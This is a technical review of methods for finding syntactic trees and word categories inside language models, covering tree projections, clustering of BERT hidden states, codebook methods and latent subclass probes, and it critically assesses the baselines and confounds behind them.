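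Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing Intrinsic Compositionality in Transformers with Tree Projections*, measured how closely a transformer can be matched by a network of this kind. For each phrase *p* in a sentence *S*, they compute two vectors:

- v<sub>p</sub><sup>S</sup> combines the hidden states of the phrase's words when the model reads the whole sentence normally.
- ṽ<sub>p</sub> combines them when the words in the phrase can attend only to one another.

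The distance between the two is the span contextual invariance, or SCI. Despite the name, a lower value means that context affects the phrase's representation less. The SCI of a tree is the sum of the SCIs of its phrases, and the tree projection of the model is the tree with the lowest SCI.

No tree-structured network needs to be trained, because a theorem links SCI to the error of the best one:

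lowest possible error of any tree-structured network ≤ Σ<sub>S</sub> min<sub>T</sub> SCI(S, T)

The proof uses a tree-structured network that, given one chosen tree per sentence, outputs exactly ṽ<sub>p</sub> for each phrase. A large enough network can do this for any finite set of sentences, since each phrase has only one isolated vector. Its error is the distance between ṽ<sub>p</sub> and v<sub>p</sub><sup>S</sup>, summed over all phrases, which is the total SCI. The best network's error is therefore at most the total SCI, and choosing the trees with the lowest SCI gives the tightest bound.

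A low total therefore guarantees that some tree-structured network fits the transformer well on those sentences. But the network in the proof could be little more than a lookup table, so the theorem does not guarantee that it would also fit well on new phrases. A high total is also inconclusive, because some other vector might match a phrase's normal vectors better than its isolated vector does.

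To turn the bound into an exact result, Murty and colleagues assume that the isolated vector is the single vector that best represents a phrase across all the sentences that contain it. With cosine distance, the measure they used, this means that the isolated vector points in the average direction of the phrase's vectors in those sentences. They checked the assumption on random phrases, and it held approximately on two of their three datasets.

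In practice the method departs from the theorem in two ways. First, the parser makes the best cut at each step instead of searching all trees, so it may miss the tree with the lowest total. Second, the block on attention starts only after a chosen layer, because this often gave trees closer to the gold trees. Unless that layer is the first, some context affects ṽ<sub>p</sub>, and a phrase no longer has the single isolated vector that the proof requires. Murty and colleagues chose the layer by comparing the parser's trees with gold trees, so labels affected both the results and how well the theorem applies to them.

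### Scoring how tree-like a model is

A low SCI is not enough to call a model tree-like. A model that ignored context entirely would have an SCI of zero for every tree, so no tree would describe it better than any other. The tree score therefore compares the best tree with random ones:

tree score = average over sentences of ( mean SCI of random trees − SCI of the best tree )

If random trees have an average value of 1.2 and the best tree has a value of 0.5, the score is 0.7. For the model that ignores context, both values are zero, so the score is also zero.

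Murty and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on three tasks. COGS pairs artificial English sentences with formal descriptions of their meaning, M-PCFGSET consists of nested instructions for manipulating lists, and GeoQuery turns questions about US geography into database queries. The encoder, the part of the model that reads the input, had two, four or six layers. The tree score rose during training for seven of the eight encoders. The exception was the four-layer encoder on GeoQuery, which has only 434 training examples.

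A model can become more tree-like during training without its trees moving closer to the reference trees, as happened on GeoQuery. On COGS and M-PCFGSET, the trees did move closer. The table compares the F1 of the best version of the model, which Murty and colleagues selected using gold trees, with the F1 of trees that need no model.

| Trees | COGS | M-PCFGSET | GeoQuery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree projections | 75.6 | 46.5 | 48.0 |
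| Right-branching | 75.2 | 58.1 | 69.7 |
| Random | 44.9 | 26.8 | 41.0 |

Right-branching trees score almost as well as the tree projections on COGS and much better on the other two datasets. On M-PCFGSET, the tree projections, which use no labels, produced better trees than a supervised probe, and Murty and colleagues conclude that supervised probing is less effective at discovering this structure. Their result is better evidence about the particular probe they trained than about supervised probing in general, since right-branching trees score higher than both methods on the same data.

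The tree score does not use the reference trees, so it can rise even when the induced trees match them poorly. A model could organise its computation along trees that no linguist would draw. To check that the induced trees describe the model, Murty and colleagues added a little noise to one word's input vector and measured how far another word's final vector moved. In six of the eight models, noise inside the same induced phrase had a larger effect than noise at the same distance outside it. With phrases from random trees, there was little difference. This confirms that the induced trees reflect which words influence which, but the check is not fully independent, because the method chose phrases that outside words had little influence on.

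The tree score rose when the training task had an explicit meaning or answer as its target. When Murty and colleagues instead trained encoders to predict hidden words, as BERT does, agreement with the gold trees did not improve for any model, and on COGS the tree score rose only for the two-layer model. Murty and colleagues point out that the datasets were small. COGS has about 24,000 training sentences, whereas BERT was trained on billions of words. Li and Lu's results suggest that hidden-word prediction on that scale produces context-independent phrases. Still, the experiments give no direct evidence that a general-purpose language model becomes tree-like in this sense.

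### Tree-likeness and unseen combinations

A phrase whose vector doesn't depend on its context should be easier to reuse in a new context. If "a hedgehog" appears only as a subject in a model's training data, a context-independent vector should help the model interpret "the dog chased a hedgehog". More tree-like models should therefore generalise better to new combinations of familiar words.

Murty and colleagues tested this with four-layer encoders on COGS and GeoQuery, training each five times and saving many versions during training. The tree score and agreement with gold trees both correlated better with accuracy on unseen combinations than accuracy on familiar kinds of sentences did. On M-PCFGSET, however, accuracy on familiar kinds of sentences already predicted generalisation perfectly, so the tree measures could not improve the prediction.

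The correlations compare versions of a model from different points in training. On COGS, both the tree score and generalisation tend to rise as training continues, so they would be correlated even if neither caused the other. Murty and colleagues acknowledge this and base their argument on the tree score correlating more strongly with generalisation than ordinary accuracy does. But ordinary accuracy may level off early, in which case any measure that kept rising would correlate better with late gains in generalisation.

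In a follow-up, *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023) avoid part of this problem by comparing models of different depths. They trained small language models on sentences that fit two rules equally well. In one task, the model had to change the tense of a verb and could make the verb agree with either the nearest noun or the head of the subject. Only test sentences like "the keys to the cabinet are on the table" distinguish the two rules. Models of medium depth usually learned the rule based on sentence structure, often long after they had mastered the training sentences. Very shallow and very deep models seldom learned it.

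The tree score was highest at the depth that generalised best. Two other measures, the size of the network's weights and how concentrated its attention was, rose at all depths and did not distinguish the successful one from the others. This is a stronger result than the correlation over time, although the comparison covers only three depths per task.

All the models' trees also moved towards the correct ones during training, whether or not the model generalised, and were sometimes more accurate than right-branching trees. A model could therefore contain recoverable, nearly correct trees and still fail on sentences where it needed them. The successful models differed from the others in how closely their computation followed the trees, which F1 does not measure.

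More direct evidence would come from making a model more tree-like and seeing whether it generalises better. *Sneaking Syntax into Transformer Language Models with Tree Regularization* (Nandi, Manning and Murty, 2024) does this by adding a term to the training loss. For each constituent, the term pushes the hidden state at its last word to be orthogonal to the hidden states just before and just after the constituent. For other groups of words, it does the opposite.

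Models trained this way improved by up to 9.5 points on tests of grammatical generalisation, and they needed less than half the training data to outperform ordinary models. Further training with the same term also improved Sheared Llama, a cut-down version of Meta's Llama 2. The constituents came from an automatic parser, so the method is not unlabelled, and part of the improvement may come from the information in the parser's trees. Still, the results support the idea that representing phrases independently of context helps a model generalise, which the correlations alone could not establish.

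### Trees from large generative models

Published uses of either method on large generative models appear to be rare. In 2026, Yamaki and colleagues still cited Li and Lu's parser as an example of parsing with large language models, but Li and Lu ran it only on BERT and RoBERTa and named this as a limitation.

One obstacle is that most generative models, like GPT-2, use only earlier words, so hiding the rest of "the dog chased a cat" can't change their hidden states for "the dog", "the dog chased" or "the dog chased a". These are the phrases of the left-branching tree, so that tree would have the lowest possible SCI in any left-to-right model, even an untrained one. A parser that cuts step by step may still return other trees, and the small models in the 2023 study were also left-to-right. But a search over all trees would need a different measure of context dependence. Contextual distortion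 has a similar problem, because replacing a phrase can affect only the words after it. Most generative models also have no blank marker to replace the phrase with.

In *StructLens*, Sakajo, Hudi and colleagues (2026) extracted another kind of unlabelled tree from two newer models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, by linking each token to the earlier token with the most similar hidden state. They measured how often connected pieces of the tree, such as four linked tokens, covered an unbroken stretch of text. This was most common in the middle layers and less common when they shuffled the input. In another model, OLMo2 7B, small stretches appeared earlier in training than larger ones.

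These trees describe which tokens have similar vectors, not which phrases are independent of context. They also cannot match linguists' dependency trees, because StructLens requires every token's head to come before it, whereas in a dependency tree for "the dog", "the" depends on the later word "dog". Sakajo and colleagues intend the trees to show the model's organisation, not to serve as a parse. *Multilinguality of Large Language Models From a Structural Perspective* (2026) uses the same construction to compare models across languages.

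Another approach also uses constituency tests but relies only on the model's answers. In *Active Use of Latent Constituency Representation in both Humans and Large Language Models*, Liu, Xiang and Ding (2024) told people and a GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT that John would say "she had" for "She had an idea". They then asked what he would say for "We put some orders together". The answer "we put together" deletes "some orders", which is a constituent, while "we put some" deletes "orders together", which is not.

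On English sentences with matching Chinese versions, ChatGPT deleted a constituent 87% of the time and people did so 93% of the time. On the Chinese versions, ChatGPT did so 43% of the time and people 97%. A small recurrent network given only the words and their positions was close to chance after one example, and in the first experiment it needed about 50 examples to catch up.

Liu and colleagues could build a whole tree for a sentence by pairing it with many different examples. Suppose that in 1,000 trials on "John found the cat", ChatGPT deletes "the cat" 530 times, "found the cat" 440 times and "John found" 30 times. The tree (John (found (the cat))) contains the first two phrases and accounts for 97% of the deletions, while ((John found) (the cat)) accounts for 56%. The best trees accounted for about 80% of ChatGPT's actual deletions and matched the treebank better than chance.

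The examples always deleted a constituent from the treebank, so labels influenced what the model did. The test sentences also came from well-known treebanks, which ChatGPT may have seen in training. According to the study's *Peer Review File*, Liu and colleagues responded by testing meaningless sentences such as "The obvious summer lies on the retrieval". ChatGPT still deleted constituents more often than other groups of words, but it often refused to answer. One reviewer thought the result did not strongly support a mainly syntactic explanation, and also noted that ChatGPT's answers changed with the wording of the prompt much more than people's did.

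A reader commenting on Language Log's *LLMs and tree-structuring* (2025) raises a more basic objection. Constituents tend to be coherent in meaning and to occur together in text, so a model asked to delete part of a sentence could choose the most self-contained chunk without representing the whole sentence as a tree. The nesting would then come from combining many separate answers, and the method could produce a tree that the model never computed for any of them.

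## Word categories from clustering token embeddings

A grammar needs word categories as well as trees. "The dog chased a cat" is a sentence partly because "dog" and "cat" are nouns and "chased" is a verb. Researchers can test whether a language model represents such categories by collecting the hidden states of words across many sentences, grouping the states that lie close together, and looking at what the words in each group have in common.

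Word clusters are harder to score than trees because words can reasonably be grouped by spelling, grammar, meaning or topic, and a cluster that matches any of these groupings can look right.

### How the clustering works

Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, clustered hidden states from the smaller BERT in four steps:

1. They drew 250,000 sentences, about 5 million words, from a collection of 2018 news articles.
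2. They kept about 210,000 word occurrences. They dropped words that occurred only once or more than ten times, and also closed-class words such as "the" and "of", which belong to categories that rarely gain new members.
3. They ran BERT on the sentences and recorded the hidden state of each remaining word at every layer. If BERT's vocabulary split a word into pieces, they averaged the vectors of the pieces.
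4. They grouped the vectors at each layer into 1,000 clusters.

The algorithm, agglomerative clustering, starts with every occurrence in a cluster of its own and merges two clusters at a time until 1,000 remain. Ward's criterion decides which two to merge. It picks the pair whose merger adds least to the total squared distance between the vectors and the means of their clusters. For clusters A and B with means m<sub>A</sub> and m<sub>B</sub>, a merger adds

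|A| · |B| / (|A| + |B|) · ‖m<sub>A</sub> − m<sub>B</sub>‖²

where |A| is the number of vectors in A. If the squared distance between the means is 4, merging two single words adds 2, while merging two clusters of ten words adds 20. The criterion therefore tends to merge small clusters first, which prevents one huge cluster from absorbing everything.

The method compares every vector with every other, and 200,000 vectors make about 20 billion pairs. Dalvi and colleagues estimate that this requires about 400 GB of memory, which is why they kept so few of the 5 million words.

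### What people saw in the clusters

Three annotators looked at 279 of the 1,000 clusters from BERT's final layer, together with the sentences the words came from. They judged 243 (87.1%) meaningful, meaning they could name something the words had in common. They also looked at 187 pairs of clusters that the algorithm would have merged next, and judged that 142 of the pairs would each form a meaningful larger group.

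Annotators' agreement on the first question was 0.61 on Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance. On average, each annotator's answer matched the final consolidated answer for about 92% of clusters. But nearly nine in ten answers were "yes", and two people answering at random in that proportion would agree about 78% of the time. The 0.61 probably overstates agreement between independent readers, because it compares each annotator with consolidated answers that the annotators helped produce.

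The annotators used 174 different labels. Of these, 152 were semantic (ice hockey, sea animals, places in Germany), 11 concerned spelling, 10 concerned morphology or part of speech, and one was syntactic (the first word of a sentence). The study's design favoured semantic labels in at least three ways, so these counts are not enough to conclude that BERT's final layer organises words mainly by meaning.

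- Determiners, prepositions and pronouns, whose categories are mostly grammatical, could not form clusters because step 2 had removed them.
- A word that occurs at most ten times in 5 million is more likely to be a footballer's surname than "good" or "say". Sajjad, Durrani and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Encoded Concepts in Transformer Language Models*, found that a sample of words occurring two to ten times contained many proper nouns. The obvious way to tell surnames apart is by nationality or profession, which are semantic labels.
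- The guidelines told annotators to consider semantics first and syntax second.

An automatic comparison of all 1,000 final-layer clusters gave nearly the opposite result. Dalvi and colleagues counted a cluster as matching a category if at least 90% of the word occurrences in the cluster belonged to that category. 297 clusters matched a part of speech, 229 a pattern of capitalisation, and only 96 a tag from a standard semantic inventory. That inventory has tags such as "person" but none for ice hockey players, so it misses many distinctions the annotators noticed. Whether the clusters look grammatical or semantic therefore depends heavily on the categories they are compared with.

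The 87.1% also lacks a baseline. People can find patterns in words picked out by random directions, and a few random rare words from the news might well pass as "names". The annotators could also have judged shuffled clusters, or clusters from an untrained BERT, without knowing which were which. Comparing the results would have shown how much of the 87.1% to credit to BERT.

Some clusters are convincing even without a baseline. One contained decimals used as percentages, as in "9.6%", and its closest neighbour contained decimals used for money, as in "9.6 billion euros". The numerals look alike, so BERT must have used the context to separate them. Another cluster contained "housekeeping", from a headline about welfare staff's "good housekeeping", along with words for female roles such as "Granny" and "Nanny". The headline doesn't mention women, so the association presumably comes from BERT's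 training text.

Dalvi and colleagues then turned the annotated clusters into a dataset, the BERT ConceptNet. They trained a classifier to assign new words to the clusters. Its precision was 75% before they filtered out all but the assignments with a confidence above 0.97, which left 997,195 labelled word occurrences. They used the dataset to look for individual neurons behind very fine categories, and found that 19 neurons were enough to identify Muslim names, while a standard "person" tag needed 74. The clusters here supply the labels for a supervised probe, so the probe inherits any flaws in them.

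### Matching clusters to known categories

Annotation is slow, so Sajjad and colleagues replaced it with automatic matching in a method called ConceptX. They clustered about 25,000 different words in ten contexts each, at every layer of seven models, and compared the clusters with several inventories of categories. These covered shared letter sequences, suffixes, capitalisation, parts of speech, semantic tags, two kinds of syntactic tag, and two dictionaries that group words by meaning, WordNet and LIWC. A cluster C matches a category Z if

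|C ∩ Z| / |C| ≥ 0.9

that is, if at least 90% of the words in the cluster belong to the category. The formula printed in the paper divides by the size of the category instead. A cluster would then have to contain 90% of all nouns to count as a noun cluster, which does not fit the paper's own example, in which a cluster containing only "good" and "great" matches "adjective".

The rule measures purity but not completeness. A cluster of 20 nouns passes even if 10,000 other nouns are scattered across other clusters. A high score therefore shows only that the clusters seldom mix categories.

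The table gives the percentage of clusters that match a category, averaged over layers. The overall figure includes clusters that match any category in any inventory. The coarse parts of speech combine tags such as singular noun, plural noun and proper noun into one category.

| Model | Any category | Fine parts of speech | Coarse parts of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| XLNet | 43.6 | 17 | 39 |
| BERT, cased | 47.2 | 13 | 42 |
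| RoBERTa | 50.1 | 18 | 43 |
| BERT, uncased | 50.4 | 16 | 43 |
| ALBERT | 51.6 | 17 | 42 |
| Multilingual BERT | 66.0 | 26 | 53 |
| XLM-R | 72.4 | 24 | 47 |

The two multilingual models, multilingual BERT and XLM-R, score far above the rest. Sajjad and colleagues suggest that learning many languages is harder and forces a model to learn more about language. They also suggest that the difference may come from how the models split words into pieces. A multilingual vocabulary has to cover many languages, so it contains many short fragments and splits English words more often. In their data, multilingual BERT produced 13% more pieces than cased BERT.

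Words that share a piece can end up close together for that reason alone. Suppose a model splits two words into two pieces each, and each word's vector is the average of its pieces' vectors. If the words have different beginnings, with vectors a and b, but the same ending, with vector s, then their vectors before the first layer are (a + s)/2 and (b + s)/2. The ending cancels when one is subtracted from the other, so the squared distance is ‖a − b‖²/4. If the endings differ too, and are typically as far apart as the beginnings, the squared distance is about twice as large. Clustering will then tend to group words by their endings, even if the model has learned nothing about what the endings mean.

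The results fit this account well. The share of clusters matching suffixes ranged from 1% in cased BERT to 25% in XLM-R, and the share matching letter sequences in general reached 48%. These matches were concentrated in the lower layers, where the effect of the pieces should be strongest. The multilingual models also matched the dictionaries of meaning less often than several of the other models.

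Shared pieces are less likely to explain the whole difference in part-of-speech matches. These matches peaked in the upper layers, where matches with letter sequences had declined, and multilingual BERT still led uncased BERT by 18 points at its best layer. Some of that lead could come indirectly from spelling, because a cluster of words ending in "-ly" will consist mostly of adverbs. Counting only the clusters that match a part of speech but no letter sequence would help to separate grammar from spelling. Without that count, XLM-R's 72.4% against XLNet's 43.6% is poor evidence that XLM-R encodes more about language.

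### Other reasons for a match

Word pieces can produce clusters that match a category even if the model hasn't learned it. The table lists five other possible causes, a control for each, and what the two studies did about them.

| Problem | Possible control | Dalvi and colleagues | Sajjad and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occurrences of the same word cluster together | One occurrence per word, or a comparison with the embedding layer | Compared layers | Compared layers |
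| Common categories fill clusters by chance | Deal the same words out at random | None | None |
| A few dimensions control the distances | Rescale the dimensions and cluster again | Left to future work | None |
| The score depends on the number of clusters | Repeat with other numbers | Chose 1,000 by trial | Compared 600 and 1,000 |
| BERT-based classifiers supply the labels | Use text tagged by people | People annotated 279 clusters | None |

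Ten occurrences of "Toronto" have similar hidden states because they are the same word. A cluster containing them and ten occurrences of "Ottawa" would consist entirely of Canadian cities, but a model with one fixed vector per word could also produce it. The embedding layer, which BERT computes before it mixes in any context, is therefore a useful baseline. Matches with WordNet and LIWC categories were common there and less common in the upper layers, so they don't require contextual processing. Matches with parts of speech and syntactic tags were rare in the lowest layers and more common higher up, which is better evidence that BERT computes something about a word's role in its sentence.

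**Chance.** If most of the words belong to one category, many clusters will be pure by luck. The table shows the percentage of clusters of randomly chosen words that would pass the 90% rule.

| Share of words in the category | Cluster of 5 | Cluster of 10 | Cluster of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.03 | under 0.01 | under 0.01 |
| 60% | 7.8 | 4.6 | 0.4 |
| 80% | 33 | 38 | 21 |

Repeated words make a cluster more likely to reach 90% by chance when the rule counts occurrences, as Dalvi and colleagues' rule does. If 80% of the words are nouns, 200 independently chosen occurrences have less than a 0.1% chance of being at least 90% nouns. But if the 200 occurrences are 20 words with ten occurrences each, and each word stays in one category, the chance is 21%, the same as for 20 single words.

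Superlative adjectives are far too rare for a cluster of them to arise by chance. Chance matches are more of a concern for coarse parts of speech. Merging the tags into coarser ones raised the matches for cased BERT from 13% to 42%, and both studies conclude that models learn a coarser hierarchy than the one linguists use. But merging tags can never lower the score, since a cluster of singular nouns is also a cluster of nouns, and it makes chance matches more likely because each category becomes more common. The same applies when Sajjad and colleagues explain clusters by combining tags. Allowing up to three parts of speech per cluster covers 38% of cased BERT's clusters and 65% of XLM-R's, but without the figures for shuffled clusters it is hard to tell how far these results exceed chance.

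**Dominant dimensions.** The squared distance between two of the smaller BERT's hidden states is the sum of the squared differences in all 768 dimensions. If 767 dimensions have a standard deviation of 1 and the last has a standard deviation of 30, the last one contributes on average 900/1,667, or 54%, of the squared distance, so the clusters will largely reflect whatever it encodes.

This worry has some basis. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, found that the hidden states of unrelated words often point in similar directions, and Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, traced much of this similarity to a few dimensions. Both results concern cosine similarity, which compares directions. A dimension with the same large value for every word inflates cosine similarity but cancels out of the Euclidean distance that Ward's criterion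 uses, so clustering suffers only if the dominant dimensions also vary a lot from word to word. Dividing each dimension by its standard deviation and clustering again would test this. Sajjad and colleagues left the vectors untransformed to stay close to the model's own space, which is reasonable but leaves the question open.

Many small clusters inflate purity, so the number of clusters affects the results. Sajjad and colleagues tried two standard methods for choosing it. The elbow method, which looks for the point where adding clusters stops helping much, found no such point. The silhouette method, which scores clusters on how compact and well separated they are, selected ten. Either result may mean that the hidden states have no natural number of groups at this scale. After trying values from 200 to 1,600, Sajjad and colleagues chose 1,000 as a compromise between very large clusters and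 tiny ones. With 600 clusters, the same kinds of category peaked in the same layers. This supports the claims about layers, but the percentages in the table of models still come from only one choice of cluster number.

**Labels from BERT.** To find out which words were nouns, both studies trained BERT-based taggers on annotated text and ran them on the news sentences. Such a tagger makes mistakes where BERT's hidden states are misleading, so its errors may agree with BERT's clusters. This effect is probably small, because the taggers were 95% to 97% accurate in Sajjad and colleagues' tests, and only XLNet scored lower overall than cased BERT. The labels for capitalisation, letter sequences, WordNet and LIWC do not depend on a tagger.

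Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2022) ran what amounts to a positive control in *On the Transformation of Latent Space in Fine-Tuned NLP Models*. They used a stricter rule, which set a 95% threshold and counted only clusters with more than five different words. In ordinary BERT, at most 23% of a layer's clusters matched a part of speech. After they trained BERT further to tag parts of speech, the figure rose to about 84%, so the method does detect categories when they dominate the hidden states. The 84% overstates how well the method works, because the reference labels came from another BERT trained on the same task, and the two networks would tend to make the same mistakes.

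Durrani and colleagues' experiment on sentiment avoids this circularity because people had labelled the sentences as positive or negative. They looked for clusters whose words came almost entirely from sentences with one label, and found them in the final layers of models trained on sentiment. As a baseline for chance, they ran the original models on the same sentences and found no such clusters, which indicates that the clusters in the trained models didn't arise by chance.

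### Newer ways of grouping hidden states

Hierarchical clustering cannot handle much more text than these studies used. Yu, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts*, replace it with vector quantisation. A small network transforms each hidden state, and the method replaces the result with the nearest vector from a fixed-size list, the codebook. A second network reconstructs the original hidden state from that vector alone, and training adjusts both networks and the codebook to reduce the reconstruction error. Words that share a codebook vector form a group.

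The method processed 500,000 hidden states in about nine minutes with 2.5 GB of memory. Hierarchical clustering needed 229 GB of memory for 200,000 hidden states and failed on larger samples. Larger samples reduce the need to discard common words, although Yu and colleagues still kept only 20 occurrences of each word. The codebook size still needs tuning.

They also stopped matching groups against linguistic categories. Instead, they removed a group's direction from the hidden state that a model uses to classify a text, and measured how much the model's confidence changed. Their groups had the largest effect in six of nine comparisons with hierarchical clustering and k-means, a faster clustering method. The margins were clearest for generative models. For Llama 2 on toxic comments, the change was 0.123 for their groups, compared with 0.080 for hierarchical clustering and 0.050 for k-means.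 With RoBERTa on news topics, all three methods scored between 0.718 and 0.726. This test needs no BERT-based tagger, and a cluster doesn't score higher on it just because it happens to be pure. But a group that contained only repeated occurrences of "excellent" could do very well on film reviews, so the test provides little evidence about whether the groups are categories.

*Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* (Garg, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses a codebook to predict a higher layer's hidden states from a lower layer's, for example layer 12 of BERT from layer 8. Its most useful check compares the codebook vectors that the same word receives in texts with different labels. In film reviews, "entertainment" went to one vector when the review was negative and to another when it was positive. Across models and datasets, the most common vector changed with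 the text's label for 28% to 76% of content words. Word identity alone cannot produce a systematic split like the one for "entertainment". But the most common vector for a word that occurs only a few times may differ between two sets of texts by chance, so the percentages need a comparison with shuffled labels.

Garg and colleagues also compare purity with chance, but their baseline is too low for small groups. With RoBERTa on film reviews, an average of 69.1% of the words assigned to a codebook vector came from texts with that vector's more common label. They compare this with 50%, the share of each label. The baseline should instead depend on group size, because one label is usually ahead by chance, and its average lead is larger in small groups. If words are drawn at random from two equally common labels, the more common label covers 69% of them on average in a group of five and 54% in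 a group of 100. Some of the 400 vectors were probably rare, since they were used so unevenly that their effective number was only about 139.

They varied the codebook from 50 vectors to 1,200. The number effectively in use levelled off, rising only from 139 with 400 vectors to 185 with 1,200, which hints that the data limit the number of groups. In a removal test like Yu and colleagues', the codebook method had the largest effect in five of twelve settings and ordinary clustering in three. In the most extreme case, RoBERTa on film reviews, removal cut a classifier's accuracy from about 87% to 6%. Guessing would give about 50%, so the removal reversed the sentiment rather than erasing it. Taking a "positive" direction out of a positive review apparently makes the review look negative to the classifier.

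Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026), in *The Signs Were Always There*, address more of the confounds and test four newer models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. They feed each token in the vocabulary to the model on its own and record only whether each dimension of its hidden state is above or below that dimension's average. For each token, they find the 60 others with the most similar above-or-below pattern, then cluster them using the dimensions on which those 60 differ. The 60 tokens nearest to "France" split into groups that include capitals and neighbouring countries.

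The procedure uses only the sign of each embedding value, so a dimension with very large values has no more influence than any other. Each token appears once, so repeated occurrences cannot form a cluster, although a vocabulary may contain several variants of one word. A cluster counts only if its members' signs are more predictable than those of a matched random set by at least one bit per member. In three untrained models, the procedure found one cluster in total from 600 starting tokens, and its members had nothing obvious in common.

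The number of groups is still partly a choice. A compression criterion determines how many clusters to make from each token's neighbours, but a separate threshold determines when two clusters are similar enough to merge. Nalagatla and colleagues found between 37,327 and 682,323 groups per catalogue, and acknowledge that the threshold affects the count. They also report that held-out members can be matched to their groups almost perfectly. This result is close to guaranteed, because they held the members out only after the clustering had grouped them for having similar signs.

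Because the method reads tokens in isolation, its clusters cannot depend on context, and it could not discover BERT's distinction between a number used as a percentage and the same number used as a price. Some of what the clusters capture carries over to running text. For 69% to 83% of words with two meanings, the word's signs fitted a group better in a sentence that used the matching meaning. The signs of "date", for example, fitted the fruit group better in a sentence about fruit than in one about something else. But the method found a similar number of groups when it used only the fixed vectors that the models assign to tokens before the first layer. For Gemma 3, it found 480,798 groups there and 422,645 at layer 26. Many of these categories may therefore be properties of the vocabulary.

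## Finer categories from a probe given only a yes-or-no label

Clustering groups hidden states by whatever makes them most alike, which may be spelling when the researcher is interested in meaning. Labelling the categories would direct a probe to the right property, but the probe could then learn the categories from the labels. Michael, Botha and Tenney (2020), in *Asking without Telling*, tried a compromise called latent subclass learning. Their probe learns one coarse distinction from labelled examples, such as whether a phrase is a named entity (a person, place, date and so on). It has to reach its answer through unnamed subclasses, and the examples are not labelled by subclass. If the subclasses separate people from dates, the probe cannot have learned that distinction from the labels.

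### How the probe works

An ordinary linear probe computes a single score and converts it into the probability of "yes". This one computes N scores, one for each subclass. The score for subclass *i* is z<sub>i</sub> = W<sub>i</sub>x, where x is the vector for the phrase and W<sub>i</sub> is a row of learned weights. Then

P(yes | x) = σ( log Σ<sub>i</sub> e<sup>z<sub>i</sub></sup> ) = Σ<sub>i</sub> e<sup>z<sub>i</sub></sup> / ( 1 + Σ<sub>i</sub> e<sup>z<sub>i</sub></sup> )

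where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−t</sup>). One high score is enough for a "yes". The probability of subclass *i* is its share of the sum, e<sup>z<sub>i</sub></sup> / Σ<sub>j</sub> e<sup>z<sub>j</sub></sup>, and the phrase goes to the subclass with the highest score.

So far, nothing stops the probe from putting every entity into one subclass. Michael and colleagues therefore added two terms to the usual cross-entropy loss for the yes-or-no answer:

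loss = cross-entropy + α · [ log N − H(average C) ] + β · [ average H(C) ]

Here C is the distribution over subclasses for one phrase, and the averages run over a batch of examples. The entropy H is zero when one subclass has all the probability and log N when all subclasses share it equally. The α term penalises leaving subclasses unused across the batch, and the β term penalises spreading a single phrase's probability over several subclasses. Michael and colleagues used 32 subclasses and set both weights to 1.5. With equal weights, the two terms together maximise the mutual information between phrases and subclasses.

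### Two subclasses that both mean "yes"

Suppose a probe has two subclasses and receives four entities: "Marie Curie", "Isaac Newton", "Tuesday" and "last March". For "Marie Curie", let e<sup>z</sup> be 8 for subclass 1 and 1 for subclass 2. The probability of "yes" is then 9/10, and subclass 1 gets 8/9 of the subclass probability. The probability of "yes" would still be 9/10 if the values were 1 and 8, or 4.5 and 4.5, so the label does not determine the subclass. The table gives the two extra terms for four ways of treating the entities, all equally good at the yes-or-no task.

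| Assignment | Unused subclasses | Hesitation | Sum × 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four lean to subclass 1 | 0.34 | 0.35 | 1.04 |
| All four evenly split | 0 | 0.69 | 1.04 |
| People lean to 1, dates to 2 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.52 |
| "Marie Curie" and "Tuesday" lean to 1, the others to 2 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.52 |

The extra terms rule out the first two assignments but do not distinguish between the last two. Which of those the probe learns depends on the vectors and the form of the probe. The probe applies the same weights to every phrase, so it can easily group the two people only if their vectors share something that the dates' vectors lack.

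Ohl, Mattei and Precioso (2025), in *A tutorial on discriminative clustering and mutual information*, describe a model without this restriction, which can assign each data point to any group regardless of the point's position. When trained to maximise mutual information on data with three obvious clusters, the model produced balanced groups that matched none of the clusters.

### How well the subclasses match standard labels

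Michael and colleagues trained the probe, a small network, on top of frozen models. It mixes each model's layers, combines the tokens of a phrase into one vector, and passes that vector through a hidden layer. The main tasks were to tell named entities from other noun phrases, constituents from random groups of words, grammatically linked words from unlinked ones, and a verb's arguments from nearby phrases that are not its arguments.

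They scored the subclasses with B³. An example's precision is the share of its subclass that has the same standard label, and its recall is the share of all examples with that label that are in its subclass. If the data has ten people and a subclass contains eight of them plus two dates, each of those eight has a precision and recall of 80%. The table gives results for named entities with the large BERT. The effective number of subclasses gives less weight to rarely used subclasses, and is 9.7 for the annotators' labels.

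| Probe | F1 | Effective subclasses | Yes/no accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the entity types | 87 | 8.6 | 94 |
| Subclasses, both extra terms | 48 | 7.0 | 88 |
| Subclasses, no extra terms | 41 | 2.9 | 96 |
| Subclasses, unused-subclass term only | 27 | 4.8 | 96 |
| Subclasses, hesitation term only | 23 | 1.0 | 93 |
| Everything in one subclass | 23 | 1.0 | – |

Each term fails on its own in the same way as in the invented example. With only the hesitation term, the probe uses a single subclass, and with only the other term, it spreads a typical phrase over about 31 of the 32 subclasses. With neither term, the probe still scores 41, so the yes-or-no task and the form of the probe account for most of the gain over a single subclass. The choice of 32 subclasses matters less, since the probe effectively uses seven and larger numbers gave similar results. However, Michael and colleagues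 chose the weights of the terms by F1 against the standard labels, which is indirect supervision.

Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2020), in *Subclass Distillation*, developed a similar classifier at about the same time and tested it on images. They merged ten classes, such as cats and ships, into two groups of five and trained a network to tell the groups apart. The subclasses it formed within each group matched the original classes for 39.3% of images, or 64.6% with a loss term that encouraged the network to use all the subclasses. Knowing the group and guessing the class would give 20%, and the best fully unsupervised method at the time reached 57.6%. A coarse label can therefore help a network find real subclasses, although the 64.6% and 57.6% results each varied by about five points between runs. The task was also easier than probing BERT because the network was given the correct number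 of subclasses per group.

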